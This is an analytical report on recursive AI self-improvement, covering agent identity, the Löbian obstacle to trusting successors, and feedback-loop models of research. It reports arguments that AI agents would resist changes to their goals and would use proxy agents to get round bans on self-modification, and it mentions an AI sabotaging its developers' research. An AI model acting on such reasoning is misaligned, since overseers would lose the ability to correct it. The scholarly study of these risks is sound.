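Yudkowsky's argument requires that whatever makes the improvements is itself improved, but no single system has to improve itself. In Drexler's model, recursive improvement is "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". Once AI systems do the research, they play the role that brains play in Yudkowsky's history of invention, and developers can replace them with better ones in each round of improvement.

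When an AI system that builds AI is replaced by a better successor, neither system rewrites itself, but the algorithms that do the research change. In Engelbart's laboratory, the algorithms that did the research stayed fixed. Because they now improve too, self-improvement is recursive across several systems.

Yampolskiy's scheme covers this arrangement. He distinguishes *direct* recursive improvement, in which a system makes all the changes to itself, from *indirect* recursive improvement, which can involve people working with AI or several AI systems working together. He thought the present mixture of scientists and improving software was only a limited version of the indirect kind, and he wouldn't call it self-improvement because the scientists themselves are not enhanced. That objection would no longer hold in a laboratory where AI systems had replaced the scientists. Yudkowsky's point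 about Engelbart still applies wherever people supply the hardest ideas.

Drexler's reply removes the need for a self-rewriting agent, but it doesn't make the process slower, because the arithmetic of k is the same whether the improvements come from one program or a thousand. Yudkowsky could still defend a claim about where the improvement would happen. Engineers already need today's processors to design tomorrow's, and he accepted that humanity's growth looks explosive next to the rest of the biosphere. He asked whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could do the same relative to human society, and he thought it could, partly because he expected the components of general intelligence to work much better inside one mind than as separate systems around the world. That argument is close to Ngo's doubt about dividing research into services, and showing that a distributed loop is possible doesn't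 answer it.

### Rapid improvement without a seed AI

By 2022, Yudkowsky's own colleagues had stopped treating the self-rewriting agent as essential. Nate Soares then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, where Yudkowsky worked. In a post that year, Soares wrote that the important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it left humans far behind, not that a seed AI would arrive. He still thought recursive self-improvement was a correct argument for this, but the likely order of events had changed, because people might fumble their way to an AI with drastic abilities before it had done much to improve itself.

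In the discussion that followed, Soares said that self-improvement would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in the huge opaque models developers were building. He guessed that some self-modification would probably play a part but could imagine that it wouldn't. He also admitted that he and Yudkowsky might have confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds. He gave human evolution as an example of another threshold. Natural selection changed the ancestors of humans until they crossed a line that chimpanzees didn't, and after that their abilities grew by a process that was neither natural selection nor the rewriting of brains. He expected more shocks of that kind.

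Yudkowsky had drawn a similar lesson from AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. AlphaGo Zero improved under a training procedure that people had written and that did not change, so it belongs on Yampolskiy's middle level. Returns may well diminish at that level, but they can start to do so far above human ability. However, Go is an unusually favourable case, with fixed rules and unlimited practice games, and few companies were competing to play it well.

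Soares's main critic in the discussion was Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano agreed that AI would eventually improve AI and that progress would then be fast. But he expected AI to master AI research at roughly the same time as other jobs. He guessed, using figures he called made up, that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. AI would automate parts of the research while people still contributed to the rest, so progress would speed up over years. On this view, k passes 1 well before anything dramatic happens, possibly without anyone noticing.

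Christiano also thought the improvements would resemble ordinary research results, which other companies can copy. Yudkowsky had once suggested that an AI might have something like a sense for code that humans lack. Christiano pointed out that the AI systems writing code were learning to do it in much the same style as people and with the same tools. He predicted that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and probably about a trillion.

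Drexler, Soares and Christiano can therefore all accept that AI will improve AI until it far exceeds human ability, and that this does not require any program to rewrite its own source code. They still disagree about whether the decisive abilities will come gradually or all at once, and whether they will spread between developers or stay with the first to get them. Soares expects thresholds, after which a system can do many new things together, as humans could take up physics and biology without evolving a new organ for each. If he is right, tests on one system may reveal little about the next, even if the same laboratory builds both a few months apart. Christiano expects trends that people can measure and extend. On his view, developers would meet weaker versions of most problems before the serious ones, and their rivals would be close behind.

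## What makes the rewritten agent the same agent

An agent improves *itself* only if it is still the same agent after the change. This is clearly so when a program corrects a line of its own code. It is much less clear when a program designs a replacement that shares none of its code, yet people call both "self-improvement".

Suppose a haulage company uses an agent to schedule its lorries. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, and it aims to deliver goods on time at low cost. There are at least four ways to decide whether next year's scheduler is the same agent:

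- *Running program*: it has kept running since this year without a break.
- *Descent*: its code or weights come from the old ones through copying and editing.
- *Goal continuity*: it has the same aims.
- *Role*: it does the same job for the same operator.

### Four ways to improve a scheduler

The agent might edit its code in place, rewriting the part of its scaffold that ranks routes and loading the new code while the program runs. It is still the same running program, with the same lineage and the same job. Its goals are probably the same too, but if the new code counts a delivery as late only when the customer complains, the agent now has a slightly different goal.

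Instead of rewriting itself, an agent might train a new model from random weights, hand over its job and stop. The new model inherits no code or weights, though it may have picked up some of the old model's traits by training on its output. Its goals are whatever the training produced.

The agent might instead edit a copy of itself while the original keeps scheduling lorries. The copy descends from the original but runs separately, and it has no job until the company gives it one. Finally, the agent might improve a tool, such as the route-finding program it calls, without changing itself.

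| How the agent improves | Same running program? | Descent from the old agent? | Same goals? | Same role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits its code in place | Yes | Yes | Depends on the edit | Yes |
| Trains a new model and hands over | No | No | Depends on the training | Yes |
| Edits a copy while the original runs | No | Yes | Depends on the edit | Not yet |
| Improves only a tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

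The agent is clearly the same by every criterion only in the case of the new tool, where nothing inside the agent has changed, but then it is unclear whether the agent has improved at all. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as its language models plus a "harness", which includes its tools, so the new tool would count as a change to the system. This survey of recursive self-improvement also covers methods in which a separate "teacher" program writes the changes. The system that makes the improvement therefore need not be the one that improves, unless both are counted as parts of one system.

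An agent can modify itself by editing its program in place, or it can build a successor and hand its role over to it. The running program and its line of descent continue through self-modification but end at the handover. The role continues in both cases, and the goals can survive or disappear in either.

None of the four criteria quite captures what people mean by "the same agent". Most software has to restart to load new code, and it would be odd to call a scheduler a new agent because it saved its memory and restarted a second later. An edited copy still descends from the original even if it tries to make every lorry late, and a replacement bought from a competitor would have the same role as the old scheduler.

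If the edited copy and the untouched original are both the same agent as last year's scheduler, they should also be the same agent as each other. But only one has changed, and the company can switch off either without the other. Descent is therefore more like parenthood than identity, since one system can have many descendants. Likewise, one agent can have the same goals as many others.

Even when an agent built on a language model edits itself in place, it is unclear how much of itself it is changing. Zhang and colleagues argue that complete self-modification requires the "computational unit" being improved to recover and change an adequate description of its own structure. If that unit is the bare language model, the description has to cover its parameters. The scheduler might be able to open every file in its scaffold but not inspect the weights that produce its decisions. It could then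 rewrite all of itself or almost none, depending on where someone draws the system boundary.

### The danger follows the goals

The classic safety worry is that an agent with harmful aims becomes far more capable and keeps those aims. Suppose the scheduler has come to pursue punctual deliveries no matter how much this harms other people. If it edits its code to make itself much more capable, it becomes more dangerous. If it instead hands over to a new model with the same aim that is just as capable as the edited scheduler, the danger is much the same, although neither the program nor the weights continue. But if an edit happens to remove the aim, that danger goes away, even though the program still runs, descends from the original and has the same role.

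The worry therefore depends mostly on goal continuity. Developers who have given an agent good goals have the opposite worry, that the next change won't preserve them. The other criteria still matter in practice, because an operator who wants to stop the agent has to know which programs are running, and the role determines which accounts and machines a successor can use.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

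The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent would have its own reason to care about goal continuity. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008) claims that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their *utility functions* (the scores they assign to possible outcomes) from modification. The agent doesn't need to value its goals as such, because keeping them is an instrumental aim, useful for achieving whatever else it is trying to achieve.

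The transcript of a talk he gave on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), includes the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. Let u be the agent's present utility function and v the proposed new one. Before it changes anything, the agent compares

E[u | keep u] with E[u | adopt v],

where E is the expected value. An agent that burns books will do badly by u, so the book lover refuses.

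Both sides of the comparison use u, and the argument depends on this. If the agent instead judged each option by the utility function it would have afterwards, it would compare E[u | keep u] with E[v | adopt v]. It could then get maximum utility by adopting a v that assigns maximum utility to doing nothing. Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds for agents that foresee the effects of changing their goals and judge those effects by the goals they have now.

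Steve Omohundro thought that an agent able to modify itself would want to improve but would be cautious about doing so. A better algorithm would help the agent for the rest of its future, but a subtle change to its goals would do damage for just as long. The agent would therefore study itself before changing anything. It would also write out its goals, because later versions would make changes of their own and need to know what those changes were for.

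Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his claim that agents will try to preserve their utility functions. An agent's utility function might refer to its own contents, so that the agent scores higher by changing it. Storing the function might take so much memory that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. An agent might also adopt a real desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attacks. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a system facing destruction might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones, which suggests that agents would bargain over their goals when they can't fully protect them.

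In the talk, Omohundro also explained why a ban on self-modification would probably fail. Designers might give an agent a revulsion to changing its own source code. If improvement still served its goals, the agent could build "proxy agents" to do the modified computations, or add a new layer of software and change only that. If only the original code counts as the agent, it would not have modified itself. A ban defined in terms of code or weights can't stop an agent from passing on its goals in other ways.

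All this assumes that the agent has something like a utility function. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to develop one, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources and others can exploit it. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. This gives a system that examines itself a reason to remove its inconsistencies. But the argument doesn't show that today's language models have stable goals to protect, or that developers will build systems that have them.

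### Trusting a successor

An agent that wants its goals to survive also has to decide whether to trust its next version. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They looked for agents that would approve building very similar agents, which would approve others in turn, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

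Like the Gödel machine, the agents in their basic model act only on proofs. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that doing so is safe. It is considering a successor that finds proofs faster but follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The difficulty arises as follows:

1. The agent can't list in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, it would have little use for a better successor.
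2. It can prove something more general. Whenever the successor takes an action, there will be a proof from T that the action is safe.
3. To approve the successor, the agent has to get from "there is a proof that the action is safe" to "the action is safe". It therefore needs to prove from T that, for every action a, if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
4. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P itself.
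5. Let P be "a is safe". If T proved the general statement in step 3, it would also prove that every action is safe, including opening the valve that bursts the tank.
6. So if the axioms are any good, the agent can't prove that statement and can't approve the successor in this way.

Löb's theorem is surprising because trusting one's own proofs seems harmless. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged set proves that T doesn't prove P, which means that adding "P is false" to T leads to no contradiction. The enlarged set therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T already proves P.

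The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms if T can prove those axioms sound. But each generation would then reason from weaker axioms than the one before, which is a poor basis for a long series of improvements.

The obstacle arises whether or not the successor is a different agent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds it in a machine that modifies its own source code, because the machine can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound. It also arises for an agent that doesn't modify itself but plans to rely on whatever it proves tomorrow. An agent can meet all four criteria of sameness and still be unable to prove that it should trust its later self.

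### Ways round the obstacle

*Paradoxes of rational agency* describes an easier version of the problem in which the second agent only thinks and the first agent does all the acting. In the chemical plant, the second agent could search for proofs, but the first would decide whether to open each valve. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. If the second agent may also act, the first has to affirm in advance every judgement the second might make, which is much harder.

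The problem remains for agents with limited computing power. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. Changing the logic can help. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two alternatives that avoid this.

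These results are still far from a general theory of trust between versions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the results at the time covered only limited kinds of decision-making, such as looking for an outcome above some threshold of acceptability. It adds that an agent faces the problem of passing on the right values more directly when it builds another agent than when it relies on its future self.

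Another approach drops the requirement of proof. In 2013, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can be 99% confident in its successor's judgement without claiming that every proof the successor finds is correct. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this observation to sketch tiling results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility.

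Demski and colleagues define an *agent-moment* as an agent making a single decision, and an *agent-over-time* as a collection of agent-moments that we group into a single identity. Whether the rewritten agent is the same agent therefore depends on how we choose to group the agent-moments. One agent-moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The two don't have to belong to the same agent, so the definition also applies to a person deciding whether to trust an AI.

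Demski and colleagues' simplest result concerns an agent that decides in a single calculation how to respond to everything it might observe, which no powerful agent could realistically do. They assume that the agent's rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. A robot that rewires itself to turn left then does exactly as well as one that just turns left, so the agent never has a reason to prefer self-modification. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already made all its decisions never has to trust a later one.

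An agent that makes one decision at a time does have to trust its other decisions, and this can go wrong. In an example from Demski and colleagues, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red as well and get $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a reason to change how it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent won't want to modify itself if such problems never arise, but they call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones.

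### Salib's reluctant AI

The tiling researchers ask how an agent could safely approve a successor. The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks an agent without a good answer might not build one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because they would face their own version of the alignment problem. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how such a system would act.

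In Salib's main example, an AI called AI1 makes paper clips and considers training a better system, AI2. It could give AI2 the same *objective function*, the formula that produces rewards during training. But an AI can learn a goal that was only correlated with reward in training, a problem called *goal misgeneralization*. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key, although half were useless.

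AI1 might similarly have learned to value bending metal into paper-clip shapes rather than making paper clips. If AI2 discovers that casting them is more efficient, it may learn to value casting. AI2 would then make more paper clips and score better on the shared objective function, but it would be a dangerous failure by AI1's learned goal. AI1 can't copy that goal into AI2, because it is spread over billions of parameters that nobody, including AI1, knows how to read.

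Salib sets aside the question of whether AI1 and AI2 are the same system and says that only the preservation of goals matters. When readers raised the question on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety forum, Salib (posting as petersalib) replied that building a successor and editing one's own code carry the same risk. He added that a new version with different goals wouldn't want to change back. An agent that edits its own code may therefore be unable to undo a mistaken change to its goals, because the new version wouldn't consider the change a mistake.

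An AI that copies itself exactly can still create a competitor, even though copying seems safer because it involves no training. Suppose AI1's goal is to maximise the metal that *AI1* bends, and each copy has the same goal about itself. The copies would then compete with AI1. Salib thinks such self-referential goals are likely, because training normally rewards a system for what it does rather than for what happens elsewhere. The question of identity matters to an agent with such a goal, because it can't judge a successor's work without deciding whether the metal the successor bends counts as its own.

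Better hardware is the hardest case for Salib's argument. A faster processor needn't change what AI1 values, and he concedes that this is a relatively low-risk way to improve. But he argues that getting better hardware might require building something as conspicuous as a semiconductor factory, and that running much faster could change an agent's priorities. The first point is weak if the agent can rent computing power, and the second is speculative.

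Salib expects an AI to acquire three abilities in this order: recognising the danger, improving itself and aligning a better system. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were easier than self-improvement, an AI could improve itself without fear, but people would then probably solve alignment too.

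Others draw the opposite conclusion, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." Salib accepts that greater intelligence is useful, but thinks the risk of losing the goal outweighs the benefit.

Whether it does depends on what happens if the agent stays as it is. Let W be how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve unchanged, V how much an improved version with the same goal would achieve, and p the chance that the goal survives. If a version with different goals achieves nothing the agent values, improvement is worthwhile when

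pV > W.

If V is 100 and W is 10, the agent should take any chance better than one in ten. Salib observes that developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An agent that expects this has a very small W, so caution won't protect its goals for long. Salib also raises the possibility that it might try to sabotage its developers' research instead, but that would be risky too. His argument works best for an agent that is secure and already effective, and fails for one with little to lose.

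Developers can also train the next model without asking the present one. Salib accepts that people might make AI superhuman this way. He also excludes from his argument narrow systems that help people improve AI but have no model of their own goals, a group that includes many of the services Drexler describes. Even if Salib is right about reluctant agents, recursive technology improvement could continue without their consent.

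### "Self" as a feature of the loop

A writer can describe recursive self-improvement without deciding whether any agent stays the same. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the term for recursive technology improvement. They say in a footnote that they use "self" in "a purely structural way", meaning that the process refers back to itself, and that they would be equally happy to call it "recursive auto-improvement".

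One account describes three kinds of improvement by analogy with human evolution. The "genetic" kind changes the code and designs that people or programs use to build AI systems. The "memetic" kind comes from reusable products of earlier work, such as software tools, proofs and training data. In the "cooperative" kind, AI systems specialise and divide up the work, which frees resources for more systems and further specialisation.

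On this reading, editing code in place and training a new model can both be genetic improvement, and improving a tool can be memetic improvement. The criterion is whether the result feeds a closed loop, not which system is the original and which is the copy. A faster tool for testing AI code would feed such a loop, but the haulage company's better route-finder would not.

The structural reading avoids the puzzles about identity but leaves out goals. A series of models that all keep a harmful aim can have the same structure as a series whose aims change at every step. This reading therefore requires a separate discussion of alignment, which Genewein and colleagues provide. They also think a group of AI agents could have motivations distinct from those of its members, which would make the question harder for cooperative improvement. Checking that every member had kept its goals could miss a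 change in the group's goals.

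## Where a self-improving development process begins and ends

Describing self-improvement as a development process also leaves open what is improving. It could be the stock of AI technology, one laboratory or the whole industry. Drexler wrote that his model has no single place where self-improvement happens, but anyone who wants to measure or stop such a process still has to decide what belongs to it.

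The stock consists of the algorithms, training methods and tools that developers can draw on, and it is the easiest of the three to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But the stock can't improve on its own, because its methods and tools do nothing until people or machines use them.

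A laboratory contains both the staff and models that do the research and the computers that run the experiments. Its managers can also halt the work, so it is a natural unit for anyone concerned with safety. But a company's legal boundary is a poor guide to what belongs in the feedback loop, because it includes facilities unrelated to the research and excludes the published research and rented chips that the laboratory depends on.

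The whole industry includes the chips and the money to buy them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. Looking only at algorithms would miss two of these three factors. However, the industry also includes much that has little to do with AI improving AI.

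### A test of mutual contribution

A *mutual-contribution test* gives a more principled boundary than a company's legal borders. A part belongs to the self-improving process if it and the other parts help to improve each other, even if indirectly. A code-writing model and the software that trains it both pass, because the model improves the software and the software produces a better model. The company's canteen fails because better AI doesn't improve it, even though it may help researchers think.

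For other parts, the answer depends on the time span:

| Part | Does it help improve other parts? | Do other parts improve it? | Inside over three months? | Inside over five years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code-writing model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips | Yes | Yes, but slowly | No | Yes |
| X-ray sorter sold to hospitals | Only through the money it earns | Yes | No | Yes, if small contributions count |
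| Canteen | Slightly | No | No | No |

AI can help engineers design a better chip, but turning a design into a working data centre takes years, so a laboratory will have roughly the same chips after three months. An AI system that sorts X-rays does no AI research, but hospitals pay for it, and after a few years that money may have bought computers for training better models.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) deliberately uses the short time span. It holds hardware constant, replaces human researchers with AI systems and examines whether software progress alone could keep accelerating. Most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computer hardware, so a regulator who counts chip sales could miss a loop that runs entirely on chips a company already owns. Forethought doesn't expect hardware to stay constant, and notes that growing hardware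 would make an intelligence explosion more likely.

It is harder to say how small a contribution counts, because almost everything in a modern economy helps AI research a little. Freezing each part at its present version, and leaving it out if the rest keeps improving, can exclude parts that matter together. Suppose each gain in a process leads to a further gain 1.02 times as large, and three minor tools each account for 0.01 of that figure. Freezing any one tool lowers the figure to 1.01, so the gains keep growing and the test excludes that tool. The test therefore excludes all three, although freezing them together would lower the figure to 0.99 and make the gains shrink toward zero.

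Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement, sometimes without noticing. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development without human help.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is a borderline case. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 82 improvements have together made the training 33 times as fast, and people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain. METR let six AI models try, with a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report that such agents find some improvements cheaply but stop making progress after a few thousand dollars.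 Someone with a low cut-off would say the agents help to improve the training code. But the small model that the contest produces is no use for writing training code, so the agents pass the other half of the test only if the tricks they find help to train their own successors.

Researchers are also hard to classify. They clearly improve the models, but a better model may help a researcher get more done without making them a better researcher. On a strict reading, they are outside the self-improving process, which fits Yampolskiy's refusal to call a laboratory self-improving when its scientists stay the same. They are still among the most important parts of development to watch, because they can set the pace of the whole process or stop it.

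### A model and its training software

In this report's own example, which uses invented numbers, M is a model that writes code, and T is the software that developers use to train new versions of M. Neither modifies itself. At each step, developers use T to train the next version of M, and M writes changes to T. A 1% gain in T yields a 1.6% gain in M at the next step, and a 1% gain in M yields a 0.9% gain in T at the next step.

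Suppose somebody finds a trick that makes T 1% better. The effects are:

1. M gains 1.6%.
2. T gains a further 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44%.
3. M gains a further 1.44 × 1.6 = 2.304%.
4. T gains a further 2.304 × 0.9 ≈ 2.07%.

Each trip round the loop multiplies the improvement by 1.44, a factor called the *loop gain*. A trip takes two steps, so the improvement grows on average by a factor of √1.44 = 1.2 per step. The growth is smooth if M and T improve together in the right proportion. For example, if M gains 4% and T gains 3% in one step, they gain 4.8% and 3.6% in the next.

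Now suppose a 1% gain in M yields only a 0.5% gain in T. The loop gain falls to 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. An initial 1% gain in T leads to another 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on. The gains in T, including the first, still add up to 5%, but further progress depends on somebody continuing to find new tricks.

The fall from 0.9 to 0.5 could have an ordinary cause, such as a reviewer who starts rejecting M's riskier changes to T. Someone could inspect or stop the work at two points in each loop, when M's changes enter T and when developers put a newly trained M to work.

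A boundary drawn around both parts makes the combined system, S, look like a single self-improver. Each of its gains leads, through its own activity alone, to another gain 1.44 times as large. The growth is unchanged, but the handovers no longer appear because they now happen inside S. If the boundary contains only M, the same facts describe an ordinary program that developers keep replacing with better versions.

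The single boundary is enough for forecasting how fast S will improve, but it leaves out information needed to decide where to put a reviewer. Describing M and T separately is therefore still useful, even though the mutual-contribution test puts them in the same process.

### Recursive criticality

In the example, the percentages stay the same for ever. In real research, the easy discoveries tend to come first. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this into a model of what he calls an "AI–R&D system", which can include human researchers. The speed of improvement is

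ẋ(t) = r(t) · f(x(t)) · e^Φ(x(t − τ), t).

Here x is the system's ability to do AI research, and ẋ is how fast that ability rises. r is the baseline productivity of research, which more staff, money or computing power can raise. f shrinks as discoveries get harder. Φ is the boost from AI's contribution, and it depends on x at an earlier time, t − τ, because an improvement takes time to reach a working successor.

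Whether the feedback amplifies itself depends on three quantities. The *recursive gain*, a, is how strongly an increase in research ability would raise later productivity if nothing got in the way. The *operational closure*, χ, is the fraction of this gain that survives evaluation, integration and training, from 0 to 1. The *hardening rate*, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult as x rises. Burtsev combines them into a recursive reproduction number:

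R = χa / σ.

Suppose a small advance could make later research 3% more productive, but only half of that gain is realized, and the same advance makes the next discoveries 1% harder to reach. Then R = 0.5 × 3 / 1 = 1.5. The advance raises productivity by more than it raises difficulty, so its effects grow from one development cycle to the next. If R is below 1, its effects shrink.

To derive this, Burtsev considers a small deviation, ξ, from the path the system would otherwise have followed:

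ξ̇(t) = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ).

The first term shrinks the deviation because progress at the frontier has become harder. The second feeds back the deviation from one delay earlier. If χa is larger than σ, the second term outweighs the first. The system's current speed, v, multiplies both terms, so doubling a laboratory's speed by hiring people doesn't change which one is larger.

Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that AI is amplifying its own improvement, because a well-funded laboratory can progress quickly with R at 0.3. R can also pass 1 without anyone noticing, since the amplification is weak at first. The delay also limits the amplification, because a deviation can grow by at most a factor of R in each delay, however fast the research is. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, that is at most a factor of 2.25 a year.

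Operational closure (χ) measures how much AI-generated work reaches the next system, which is different from autonomy. A laboratory whose staff quickly review and adopt AI contributions can have a high χ, while χ can be low in a laboratory with hardly any people if the work keeps failing its tests. The strict reviewer in the M and T example would lower χ.

The feedback can also end by itself. Burtsev supposes that a research paradigm has a limit, X, and sets f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β, which gives a hardening rate of σ = β/(X − x). As x approaches X, σ grows without bound and R falls towards zero. In one of his scenarios, R starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1 and falls back below 1 well before the system is halfway to the limit. A new paradigm could raise X and start another round of feedback.

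Feedback can speed up development even if it never amplifies itself. In a scenario where R stays below 1 throughout, the system reaches Burtsev's illustrative threshold for superintelligence after 74 years instead of 96. These figures are not forecasts, because he chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour, and no direct measurements of a, χ or σ exist.

### Several laboratories

Burtsev also considers several organisations that learn from one another. For organisations i and j, he defines

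K_ij = g_ij / σ_i,

where g_ij is how strongly a gain at j raises research productivity at i. The reproduction number of the network is the largest eigenvalue of the table of these values, which is the factor by which gains eventually multiply as they circulate. This result assumes no delays.

Suppose a gain at either of two identical laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.5 times as large at the other. Neither laboratory would amplify its improvements on its own. But if both gain 1%, each then gains 0.7% from its own earlier gain and 0.5% from the other's, or 1.2% in total, so the pair has a reproduction number of 1.2.

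M and T are an extreme case of this. Neither contributes directly to its own improvement, so each would score zero alone, and all the amplification comes from what passes between them. Where the boundary is drawn doesn't change how fast anything improves, but it does change whether a system counts as amplifying its own improvement. If a regulator asked each laboratory separately whether it was amplifying its own improvement, they could all honestly answer no, even if they were doing so together.

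Splitting research between organisations therefore doesn't guarantee a slower process. Burtsev compares three imaginary networks, including one of closed laboratories and one where three organisations share improvements freely. In the sharing network, every organisation is below 1 on its own, and the network's research effort is the lowest of the three, yet it goes fastest from human-level AI to superintelligence. Burtsev chose all the numbers, so the comparison shows only that this can happen.

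### What stays fixed outside the boundary

Cunningham and colleagues use economics to define a closely related condition. They call progress *self-sustaining acceleration* if the technology's growth rate rises as the technology improves, while outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed. Choosing which inputs to hold fixed therefore sets the boundary of the process.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the rate at which it improves and C the capabilities of the AI. An *elasticity*, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The condition is

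ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the direct effect of today's algorithms on the search for better ones. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, this effect is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The product is the indirect effect through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable systems and those systems speed up the search. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is Ȧ/A, which goes up if Ȧ rises by more than 1% when A rises by 1%.

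With made-up values of 0.4 for the first term, 0.5 for the second and 0.8 for the third, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Algorithms continue to improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. If AI becomes twice as useful in the search, the second term doubles to 1, the total rises to 0.4 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.2, and progress accelerates. A total below 1 is less discouraging here than in the M and T example, where it meant that the effects of a single gain die out.

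Cunningham and colleagues also have a two-part version, which separates the efficiency of training models from the efficiency of running them. When models run more efficiently, a laboratory can put more AI effort into research on training, and better training produces models that find more efficient ways to run. This feedback can make the whole system accelerate when neither half would accelerate alone.

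A still wider boundary includes money. If more capable AI earns a laboratory more revenue, which it spends on chips and data, the condition gains extra terms for these loops. As long as better AI doesn't reduce revenue, the new terms can only raise the total. A laboratory that fails the condition with its chips held fixed might therefore meet it once its purchases are included. Cunningham and colleagues let the economic term represent either a country's output or one company's revenue, and note that better AI already helps companies buy more chips.

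Keeping chips outside the process could also stop the feedback altogether. Algorithmic progress so far has mostly helped large training runs. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capabilities equal min(A, T) × T, where T now stands for training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capabilities from 50 to 100. After that, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more compute. But they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their supply of compute kept growing. If that supply were fixed, researchers might look for different algorithms.

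Capabilities that customers care about may lie outside the loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which produce economic value. Only the narrow ones feed back in this version of their model, so the broad ones fail the mutual-contribution test. AI could improve at an accelerating rate at optimising training code while its medical advice improves no faster than before, although progress in one could spill over into the other.

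They also try to estimate whether the condition holds today, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. On their assumptions, acceleration requires each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4, which is below the 15% required.

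The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole, because engineers tend to overestimate the benefit and their labour is only part of research. But it is an average over 16 points, and the latest few may have had a much larger effect. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising, and conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon. Forethought was more inclined to expect acceleration, but it was considering a future in which AI has already replaced the researchers.

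### Bostrom's crossover point

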